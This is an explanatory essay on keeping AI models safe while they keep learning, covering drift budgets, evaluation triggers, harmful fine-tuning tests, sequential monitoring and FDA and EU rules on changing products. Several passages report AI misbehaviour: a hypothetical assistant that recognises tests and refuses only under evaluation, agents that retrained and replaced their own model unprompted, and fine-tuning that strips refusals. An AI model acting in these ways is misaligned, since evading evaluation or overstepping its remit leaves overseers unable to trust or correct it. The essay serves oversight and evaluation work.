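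Some companies therefore have re-evaluation points during training. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic monitored models during pretraining. If a model matched the capabilities of an earlier one that needed better security than the company had, training had to pause until that security was in place. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned run until smaller runs and evaluations had provided more evidence of alignment. That evidence is useful only if the larger run behaves like the smaller ones, and step limits rely on the same assumption.

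A month later, OpenAI proposed making this a general requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended them for AI as a tool for both companies and regulators.

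OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model was misaligned. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes safety harder to argue for than it is for an aircraft. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

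If a model never stops training, "before continuing" could mean before every update. Cursor would then need a new safety case every five hours. A more practical safety case would cover a range of future checkpoints and state the conditions under which it remains valid. For example, it might apply as long as the model's hacking score stays within 5 points of the reference model's and its refusal rate doesn't fall by more than 2 points. The developer could continue training within those limits but would have to renew the safety case before going beyond them. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry similarly allow one analysis to cover a broad category of models.

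The developer also needs time to evaluate a new model before using it to build the next one. Anthropic's experimental waiting period lasts 14 days, about half as long as the month it used to allow for a comprehensive assessment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level that worries him, in which case the waits would add only 84 days.

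Amodei has proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which would leave enough time for a month-long evaluation. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and companies could use the new model for safety work in the meantime.

### A rule with four triggers

A developer can combine the useful parts of these rules:

1. After every update, it runs a cheap automated test and compares the new checkpoint with the reference model and with the previous version.
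2. When drift in any capability or propensity approaches its budget, the developer starts a full evaluation.
3. If six months have passed since the last full evaluation, it carries out a new one, even if the cheap tests have found no change.
4. Certain events require a new evaluation regardless of the date or the remaining budget.

The quick test only has to estimate how much of each budget the developer has used and detect a sudden loss in time to undo the update. It doesn't have to establish that the model is safe. If drift reaches the budget before the full evaluation is complete, the developer has to stop making updates that add to the drift. Without this condition, the rule would determine when to test but wouldn't limit how far the model can drift between full evaluations.

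Evaluations on a fixed schedule cover changes that the quick test misses. The test may have become too easy, or nobody may have written one for the property that is changing. Even a model whose weights stay the same needs a new evaluation from time to time, because people learn to get more out of it.

Event triggers are necessary because a full evaluation applies to a particular use of a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a developer lets a chatbot run programs, or opens a restricted model to the public, the context changes even if the model stays the same. New tools, wider access and the option for customers to fine-tune the model should therefore trigger a new evaluation. So should any serious incident, because it may reveal a fault that the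 last evaluation missed.

A change in the training method should also trigger a new evaluation. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how well it could monitor models built with them, before it uses them in training. The same principle might have helped OpenAI with its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. A capability budget would probably not have triggered an evaluation, because the model had not become much more capable, but the new reward based on users' ratings would have.

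Some events require repeating only part of the evaluation. For example, before a developer gives a model access to a web browser, evaluators should repeat the tests that the browser might affect. An incident requires an immediate investigation, during which the developer may have to restrict the model.

### A budget of five index points

Suppose the budget for general capability is 5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The number is only an illustration, since nobody knows how large a step is safe. The table compares this budget with a rule requiring a full evaluation every six months.

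| Model's gain per year | Time until 5 points are spent | Gain allowed by a six-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 months | 2.5 points |
| 15 points | 4 months | 7.5 points |
| 30 points | 2 months | 15 points |

If the model improves slowly, the calendar trigger comes first, and the developer has used only half of the budget when it tests again. At 15 points a year, the budget runs out after four months. If progress then doubles, the interval shrinks to two months without anyone amending the rule. The six-month rule would allow a gain of 15 points between tests at that pace.

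At a plausible rate of growth, this budget would be stricter than Anthropic's old trigger, which was a fourfold increase in effective compute. If models gain 15 points in a year in which effective compute grows 15-fold, a fourfold increase corresponds to about 7.7 points. This conversion holds only under that assumption, because models could gain the same number of points from fine-tuning or better tools.

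The developer must start the next evaluation before all 5 points are used up, because the evaluation takes time. If it takes a month and the model gains 15 points a year, the current version will be 1.25 points ahead of the evaluated checkpoint by the time that checkpoint passes. The evaluation must therefore start when the model has gained 3.75 points, three months after the last one started.

At 30 points a year, the model gains 2.5 points during each evaluation. The next evaluation then has to start as soon as the last one ends. In general, if the budget is B and an evaluation takes d years, a developer that runs one evaluation at a time can sustain a gain of at most

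B / (2d)

points per year. With a budget of 5 points and a one-month evaluation, that is 30 points. Beyond that pace, the developer has to test faster, run overlapping evaluations or slow its updates. This is the point at which the rule limits progress instead of merely requiring tests.

Measurement error reduces the limit further. Suppose the estimated difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 1 point. To be about 95% confident that the true drift is below 5 points, the developer has to stop when the estimate reaches about 3.4. At 15 points a year, evaluations would have to start about every seven weeks, and the fastest sustainable pace would fall to about 20 points a year. More precise cheap tests would let a developer improve its model faster under the same budget.

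The other triggers can require a new evaluation before the capability budget runs out. In the earlier invented example of tiny losses, a budget of 5 percentage points for refusals would run out after 15 weeks, about two weeks before the capability budget would at 15 points a year. If the provider wanted to let the model send emails on users' behalf after only two months, it would first have to test that use, even though half the capability budget would be left.

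### Danger thresholds and steps

One could object that the size of a step is irrelevant, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how much it has improved since its last test. A weak model might gain 20 points and remain harmless, while a single point could make a stronger one dangerous. On this view, a regulator could set a threshold of danger and ignore the steps below it.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Diario TI reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels, and he proposes none in his essay.

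A developer still has to decide when to check whether its model has crossed a threshold. If a test finds the model well below the threshold, the developer needs to know how far the model can improve before the next test. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold safety margin for this purpose. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, and that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish a margin. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It replaced the margin with informal forecasts. A developer that can't predict how far its model is from a threshold has more reason to keep the step to the next test small.

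It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed some thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A developer can often measure how much two models differ more reliably than how close either is to a loosely defined danger.

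Arguments that a model is safe can depend on the steps between models being small. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. That experience is weaker evidence the more a new model differs from the earlier ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

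The objection is right that a uniform step makes little sense. A developer could allow larger steps when a model is far below a danger threshold and smaller ones when it is close, as Anthropic's footnote did. For example, the budget could be 5 points or half the estimated distance to the nearest threshold, whichever is smaller. A model 4 points below the threshold could then gain only 2 before its next full evaluation. The threshold is still necessary because a step limit alone doesn't cap the total gain. A model could become 100 points more capable in 20 steps of 5 points each without ever exceeding the limit.

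### The cost of full evaluations

Evaluating more often can also make each evaluation worse. The first version of Anthropic's policy required an evaluation every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their methods. Even so, some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and later said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness.

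Rushed evaluations are a serious problem for a drift budget because they may underestimate a model, and the developer would then start a new budget from a reference model it doesn't properly understand. If a model gains 15 points a year and each evaluation takes a month, a 5-point budget requires a new evaluation every three months, the interval Anthropic abandoned. To return to six months at that pace, the developer would need a budget of 8.75 points, including the gain during the evaluation itself.

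Developers can reduce the cost without raising the budget by automating more of the tests and repeating the expensive ones, such as trials with human experts, only when the relevant skill or the system's tools have changed. A budget also saves money when progress is slow, since the developer then has to test only on the scheduled dates.

Companies already make considerable sacrifices for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow model releases. Smaller companies might find this harder, but Amodei would apply his legislation only to frontier developers, and Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

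A drift budget requires at least the same amount of testing for each point of progress, so the companies that improve fastest pay the most. Under the six-month rule, a company that doubles its pace pays for no additional tests, and each test has to cover twice as much change. A company that cannot afford the testing required by a drift budget can spread its gains in capability over a longer period. It can still fix faults and make its product cheaper or faster to run, as long as the changes stay within the budget.

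## Testing a system that keeps learning

A full evaluation normally produces a report on one frozen model. If the model learns while people use it, the report starts going out of date on the day of release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose users gradually teach it to refuse less often. CodeBot passes its evaluation before release because it refuses to write malware and explains why, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes code that follows standard security guidelines.

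Over the next six months, CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns from them how to exploit those vulnerabilities. Nobody intended this, but the finding that it can give only limited help is no longer true, and its refusals have weakened.

CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests. Formal wording and systematic probing are more common in evaluations than in ordinary work, so it could become more cautious when it sees them. Repeating the evaluation would reveal the new hacking knowledge, but it might not show that CodeBot now refuses less often in ordinary work, because it would still refuse during the test. This example is hypothetical, and no one has documented all three changes in a single product.

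### Testing a frozen copy

The most direct way to test a system that keeps learning is to copy it at intervals, switch off learning in the copy and run the full evaluation on it. The copy has to include the whole system, not only its weights. This way, all existing tests remain usable and the live system can keep learning.

Testing a frozen copy also prevents the system from learning from the tests. If the live system were tested, the questions could end up in its memory or training data, and it might learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. For the same reason, the operator has to discard the copy afterwards and keep the transcripts out of later training.

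Test results can still influence the system through the operator's choices. An operator might try 20 versions of an update on 500 questions and release the one with the best score. If all 20 have a true score of 50% and their errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 4 points too high by luck alone. A second set of questions, not used to choose updates, would expose this because the gain would disappear on it.

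Stephanie Chan, who gave the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, suggests metamorphic testing as a partial solution to the problem of testing systems that change. The tester changes something that should not affect the system's behaviour and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change.

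Evaluators could use the same idea to check whether a system has learned to recognize tests. For example, they could rewrite a formal request for malware as a hurried message from a programmer. If CodeBot refuses the formal version 95% of the time and the casual one 80% of the time, evaluators should not trust its test results. But this method works only for differences that testers think to vary. Chan says nobody has yet applied it to continual learning, and she doubts it would be sufficient.

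### Training a model towards harm

Testing a frozen copy shows what a system has become, but not how dangerous further learning could make it. Evaluators can investigate this by training a copy to be harmful. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to do so, because anyone can download the weights, other people will modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that they consider a distribution of modified versions, and points out that ordinary tests of the released version give only a lower bound on the worst case.

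OpenAI ran such a test before it released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero with little loss of general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and another in hacking, giving it a command line and 264 competition challenges.

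The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of danger. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The hacking version improved on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every model failed all the longer exercises, which simulated attacks on a network. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

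For a system that keeps learning, a test in which experts try to train a model to be dangerous could cover thousands of future updates at once. If the experts fail, ordinary users probably won't make the model dangerous by accident. This holds only while the system's learning is less powerful than the training in the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining might have achieved more. Years of learning from millions of users could also add more than the training their attacker's budget allowed.

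The method is also much more informative about capabilities than about propensities. Developers can train almost any open model to stop refusing, so the worst-case refusal rate is nearly always zero and can't be used to predict how the model will behave after a year of normal use. A low ceiling is also possible only for a model that starts out fairly weak. Harmful training could not provide much reassurance about OpenAI's Astra, which reached the Critical level for cybersecurity without it.

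METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled. The sixth was for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how far below the threshold the trained model remained, and they would need that margin to decide how much further learning was acceptable.

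Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model with published results from harmful fine-tuning before release. It also notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in algorithm, length and training step size. If one attempt fails to make a model dangerous, a better one might succeed.

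Wallace and colleagues also warn about comparing each new model only with those already available. Each open model might add little to existing risks, but a series of them could gradually reach the High or Critical level. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one has the same weakness.

### Simulating months of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study behavioural trajectories, the paths that a system's capabilities and propensities take as it gains experience. They describe a system by its internal state z, which includes its weights and memories. At each turn it receives an input x, produces an output y and gets feedback r from its surroundings. An update rule U then produces the next state:

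z_next = U(z, x, y, r)

An ordinary evaluation keeps z fixed and tries many inputs. A trajectory evaluation lets z change, in five steps:

1. Evaluators place copies of the system in a sandbox and give each a long series of sessions. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choice of what to do next.
2. The copies receive feedback and learn from it as they would in real use.
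3. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning, measure each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then let learning continue.
4. They use these measurements to train a predictive monitor, a program that takes a system's current state and its expected inputs and forecasts its later test results.
5. After release, the monitor follows the deployed copies and warns the operator when it forecasts bad behaviour or when its forecasts become unreliable.

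The forecasts need to be calibrated, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a small working example by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within one conversation. Forecasting months of learning would be much harder, partly because the system's answers influence what its users say next.

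Each source of inputs has a weakness. A script cannot react to the system. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software that receives repeated updates, notes a similar problem, that comparing the software with recorded journeys can lead to a different verdict from carrying out its plans. Simulated users react, but perhaps not as real people would. A system that chooses its own inputs might recognise the sandbox and avoid exploring anything that would alarm its evaluators.

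The number of simulated histories also limits what evaluators can conclude. If 300 histories all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar histories would end badly, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If each of a million users had a separate copy, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 bad copies. Reducing the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 histories, all ending well.

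Despite these limits, a regulator could use the simulations to estimate how long an evaluation remains valid. For example, a system might score 30% on a hacking test at release, under a step limit of 40%. If the highest score in 300 simulated histories is 36% after three months and 43% after six, the regulator could approve the system for three months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly wants evaluation reports to state how long their findings should hold.

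### Small differences and separate end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two properties of learning systems that could make this approach fail. One is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the difference between two almost identical states grows exponentially, so forecasts fail beyond a certain time even if the forecaster knows the rules exactly.

For instance, suppose two copies of an assistant differ by 0.01 percentage points in how often they refuse harmful requests, and the gap doubles every week. After nine weeks, the gap exceeds 5 percentage points. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by just over three weeks. A monitor trained in the sandbox would then be little help in predicting what a real copy does next year.

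The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. For example, an assistant might save a note that its user dislikes warnings. It then gives fewer warnings, the user thanks it, and it saves that too, which reinforces the habit. If its first week had gone differently, the same assistant might have settled into being careful. If all the sandbox histories lead to the careful state, evaluators may never learn that the careless state exists. An attacker could search for inputs that push a copy into the careless state, and the copy might stay there after the attacker has left.

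Researchers have found both properties in simple learning systems. Small reinforcement-learning programs that interact with a changing environment can fall into cycles or behave chaotically. A Hopfield network, an early model of memory, has a separate stable state for each pattern it stores. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that the same problems are plausible in modern AI systems, for example because stored memories tend to influence what a system retrieves and stores later, but they report no experiments.

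Some fine-tuning results suggest the same thing. Emergent misalignment, for example, can depend on minor features of the training data. But those studies compared separate training runs, and nobody followed two nearly identical copies of a model to see whether the differences between them kept growing.

Evaluators could already test whether assistants with memory are sensitive to small early changes. They would start several copies from the same state, change one sentence in the first session of half of them, and give all of them the same inputs afterwards. Comparing the unchanged copies with each other would show how far they diverge through random variation in their answers alone. A clear exponential divergence in one pair would demonstrate sensitivity. If the copies stayed similar, that would show only that the system is stable in the part of its range that was tested. Sampling can provide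 evidence against chaos and unseen end states, but it cannot rule them out.

Developers could also avoid these problems by choosing a learning method such as a contractive update rule, which shrinks existing differences between copies. If the copies start out identical, each update leaves at most 90% of the old gap, and new experience adds at most 0.1 points, the gap cannot exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 point. This makes forecasts much easier. However, the shrinking also makes the system forget, because an experience would keep at most about 12% of its effect after 20 further updates.

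Pacchiardi and colleagues identify a related trade-off in a system's own goals. Rewarding curiosity makes a system visit more of its possible states, so evaluators see more of them, but it also makes the system more sensitive. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises stabilises its behaviour but may lead it into an end state that it cannot easily leave. They also suggest pausing or undoing learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system.

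They consider the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They accept that this may be true, but argue that only experiments can settle it. Until someone runs them, a developer cannot cite good sandbox results as proof that a learning system will remain safe.

### Experiments over many learning steps

The longer experiments with learning agents have focused on usefulness. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes an agent from researchers at four American universities that learns in two ways. When it fails at a task, a separate model writes a rule for avoiding the mistake and adds the rule to the agent's instructions. The system also updates a low-rank add-on to the agent's weights when the user is away or their calendar shows a meeting.

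The researchers tested it on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. The written rules alone raised the accuracy of the open model Kimi-K2.5 by up to a relative 32%. In a 30-day comparison, the complete system peaked at almost 80% around day 19. After day 25, all the versions did much worse, including those that learned nothing, because the tasks had become harder. An evaluator who tracked only the learning agent could have mistaken this for forgetting, so the reference model has to take the same tests at the same time.

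One of MetaClaw's learned rules was to back up files before any destructive operation on them, which should make the agent safer. But the published scores measure accuracy, so they do not show whether 44 days of rules and weight updates also made the agent easier to misuse.

Evidence about safety comes mostly from shorter sequences. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost more than half of its safety score over three rounds of training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite studies in which long conversations weakened a model's safeguards or reduced its abilities. They also mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, a harmless example of one propensity affecting another. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that agents with access to training tools sometimes retrained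 and replaced the model that powered them during routine software maintenance, without being told to.

Safety researchers could adopt the design of *ContinualDrive* for longer experiments. It compares each update with the starting checkpoint, counts the individual cases that got worse, reports the worst stage as well as the last, and repeats the training with different random numbers. The repetition matters because a decline after the fifth update could come from the order of the lessons or from chance. The three earlier driving benchmarks it examined did none of these four things.

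### Copies that differ between users

When a provider trains one shared model on all users' experience, evaluators have only one system to test, but any fault reaches every user. Letting each customer's copy learn separately confines a fault to one customer but gives evaluators many systems to test.

Chan describes two such populations. In one, each Fortune 500 company has its own model that is updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In the other, half of the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. In either case, evaluators could test only a small sample, and the safety of that sample would be only partial evidence about the rest.

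An average can hide the most dangerous copies. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies refuse 95% of harmful requests and the other ten refuse only 20%. The average refusal rate is 94.25%, less than one point below 95%, which would use up little of a 5-point drift budget. Yet anyone with access to one of the ten could get help with most harmful requests. An average can also hide an unusually capable copy, so a step limit should cover the most capable copy, not the typical one.

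The problem gets worse as the number of copies grows. If refusal rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of 100 copies will typically be about 5 points below the average, and the worst of a million almost 10 points below. Real populations could contain more extreme copies than a bell curve predicts, because some users will deliberately try to change their copies.

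Evaluators could divide their effort between a random sample and a targeted one. The random sample lets them estimate how common bad copies are. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad copy, they need to sample about 300 copies if one in 100 is bad, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 is. They would draw the targeted sample from copies more likely to be bad, which are those that have learned the most, work in sensitive fields such as biology or security, or belong to users who often argue with refusals. Evaluators should not use the targeted sample to estimate how common bad copies are overall, because they chose those copies for their risk.

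A copy can get the worst score by chance, even if it is no worse than the others. If 1,000 identical copies each refuse 95% of harmful requests and are tested on 100 such requests, the lowest score will probably be about 87%. The evaluators have to test the lowest-scoring copies again with new prompts before they conclude that those copies have changed.

Testing personal copies also raises a privacy problem, because their memories may contain passwords or customers' billing records. The provider could run automated tests where the copy is stored and send only the scores to the evaluators. Staff would then need permission to read the answers of a copy that failed.

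### False alarms from repeated tests

Frequent testing produces false alarms, and testing many separate copies produces more of them. A provider that tests 1,000 unchanged copies once a day at a 5% significance level can expect about 50 false alarms a day. False alarms also become more likely when a tester keeps adding prompts to an experiment and checks the result after each batch. Ten equally spaced checks raise a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm to about 19%.

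Sequential statistics allow a tester to check the results at any time without this increase. To detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 90%, the tester keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every harmful prompt:

- If the system refuses, the tester multiplies the score by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.
- If the system complies, the tester multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2.

These factors compare how likely each response is at the two refusal rates. If the system still refuses 95% of the time, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A tester who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, no matter how long the testing continues. If the refusal rate has really fallen to 90%, the alarm comes after about 160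 prompts on average.

This method works best when the change is there from the beginning. During a long period of good behaviour, the score sinks far below 1 and takes time to recover. After 1,000 prompts without change, detecting a fall would typically take about 800 extra prompts.

For a system that may change at any moment, the tester can reset the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. Factories use this method, called the cumulative-sum chart, to monitor production. False alarms will eventually happen, but the tester can control how often. With an alarm level of 100,000, false alarms come at least 100,000 prompts apart on average, and a fall to 90% sets off the alarm within about 570 prompts on average. At 200 prompts a day, that means an average of at most one false alarm every 500 days and about three days to detect the fall. A provider that monitored 1,000 copies this way would get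 at most about two false alarms a day.

The guarantees depend on an accurate reference rate. If the reference model refuses 94% of harmful requests rather than the estimated 95%, an unchanged copy will set off the alarm more often than planned. The provider should therefore test the reference model on many more prompts than it uses for a daily check. It should also divide the accepted number of false alarms among all the propensities it monitors. No statistical method helps if the system has learned to recognise the test prompts, because the results would then measure only its behaviour in tests.

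### Checks on internal mechanisms

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the parts of a network that produce refusals still work after each update. Researchers would identify these parts in the reference model, for example as features in its activations that respond to harmful requests. After each update, they would measure whether the features still respond, and whether suppressing them still makes the model refuse less. Checking 50 known features could take much less compute than trying thousands of prompts, so an operator might do it after every batch of updates. The check might also be better at revealing a missing mechanism in a system that behaves well only in tests.

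Existing tools include probes, which are simple formulas that detect a feature from a model's activations. Chan notes that probes can classify text about as well as language models for a fraction of the cost. But researchers build each probe for one fixed model. If learning rotated the direction that represents harmful requests by 60 degrees, the old probe would register only half of the signal (cos 60° = 0.5), even if the model recognised harmful requests as well as before.

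An intact mechanism doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. Chan cites research in which fine-tuned models learned a shallow "wrapper" around existing circuits. A model could keep its entire refusal mechanism but learn to bypass it, and testers who checked only for the mechanism would miss the problem.

The initiative hopes that internal changes will appear before behaviour changes and so provide an early warning. In the earlier experiment with an artificial grammar, behaviour changed before the internals did, but that experiment did not involve refusals, and damage to a safety mechanism might follow a different pattern. The initiative calls tracking mechanisms as a model learns a research gap.

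Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate these monitors on the released checkpoint, so as the system's reasoning changes, the monitors may flag harmless reasoning or miss new kinds of failure. Operators can recalibrate both probes and monitors at each full evaluation by comparing them with the new behavioural results.

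## When the law treats a model as changed

A provider that finds its model has drifted may have no legal duty to test it again, depending on what the law counts as a changed product. Medical-device regulators faced this question before AI regulators did, because makers of diagnostic software wanted to keep retraining it after approval.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from new data, that could mean an application for every round of retraining. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, section 360e-4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the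 changes in the plan without applying again, but the device has to be safe and effective without any of them.

In guidance from December 2024, FDA recommended that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also states how often the maker expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's device will adapt separately.
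2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of all of them.

The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this structure. The recommendations are not binding, but makers must follow a plan once FDA has authorised it.

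The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The same two comparisons protect against slow and sudden losses in a language model. The maker also has to keep the test data away from the people and programs that train the model. If an update fails its test, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

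Plans can cover automatic updates, which FDA calls continuous learning. FDA considers these updates more complex than ones a person reviews, and suggests that makers limit how far the software can change by itself.

A maker can't use a plan to change what the device is for. FDA illustrates this with software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan lets it retrain the model to reduce false alarms and release the new version, provided that the model still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In a second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan doesn't cover this ability and contains no method for testing it. If the maker wants to offer prediction as a feature, it has to apply again.

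In other scenarios, the users or the tests change. The maker of a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions has to file a new application before offering it directly to patients, even if the plan covers other changes to the program. In another case, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. Although the plan included the update, the maker has to apply again because it did not follow the agreed test.

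FDA can take legal action, including seizing the product, against a maker that departs from its plan.

The law also prevents losses from accumulating across products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that existed before any changes under the plan can serve as the predicate. An updated version becomes eligible only after FDA clears it in a separate application.

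FDA also recommends that the label mention the plan and describe the updates the maker has made, for instance in a version history, so that users know about the changes.

### Fibresolve and the use of plans

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the software under its plan. Some of the paper's authors work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve.

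The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. None of them was in the training data. The plan required the second version to meet the same minimum standards as the first and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse.

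| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Share of other patients correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed because both intervals lie well above −10. The improvement could be due to chance, since it amounts to three more correct answers among the patients with the disease and three more among the others. A margin of 10 points is also generous for software that initially detected only 41% of cases in this group. If each new version were compared only with its predecessor, a few updates could remove most of that ability, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compare version 2 with the version that FDA originally authorised.

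Most makers of AI devices do not use such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of them were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. A plan gives a maker permission to update, and these figures don't show how many makers used that permission. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) noted that little was known about how often AI devices were updated.

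The number may be low partly because a maker has to know its future changes when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to introduce similar plans for medical devices, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes. The alternative is a new assessment, and the paper says its cost under current European rules often leads makers to sell a static model.

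### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must carry out a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to show that it meets the Act's requirements for matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers do the assessment themselves.

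A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A retrained hiring system that still meets every requirement has therefore not been substantially modified, even if its answers are very different. The same system would need a new assessment if its provider began selling it for deciding whom to dismiss, unless the original assessment covered that use.

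Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

This is close to an American change control plan, but less demanding in two ways. The Act does not set out a detailed test protocol like FDA's, which includes comparing the changed system with both the original and the previous version. And where the provider assesses its own system, no regulator approves the planned changes before release. A provider could try to describe the planned changes so broadly that the description covered almost any change, but it would still have to show that the system remained compliant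 throughout.

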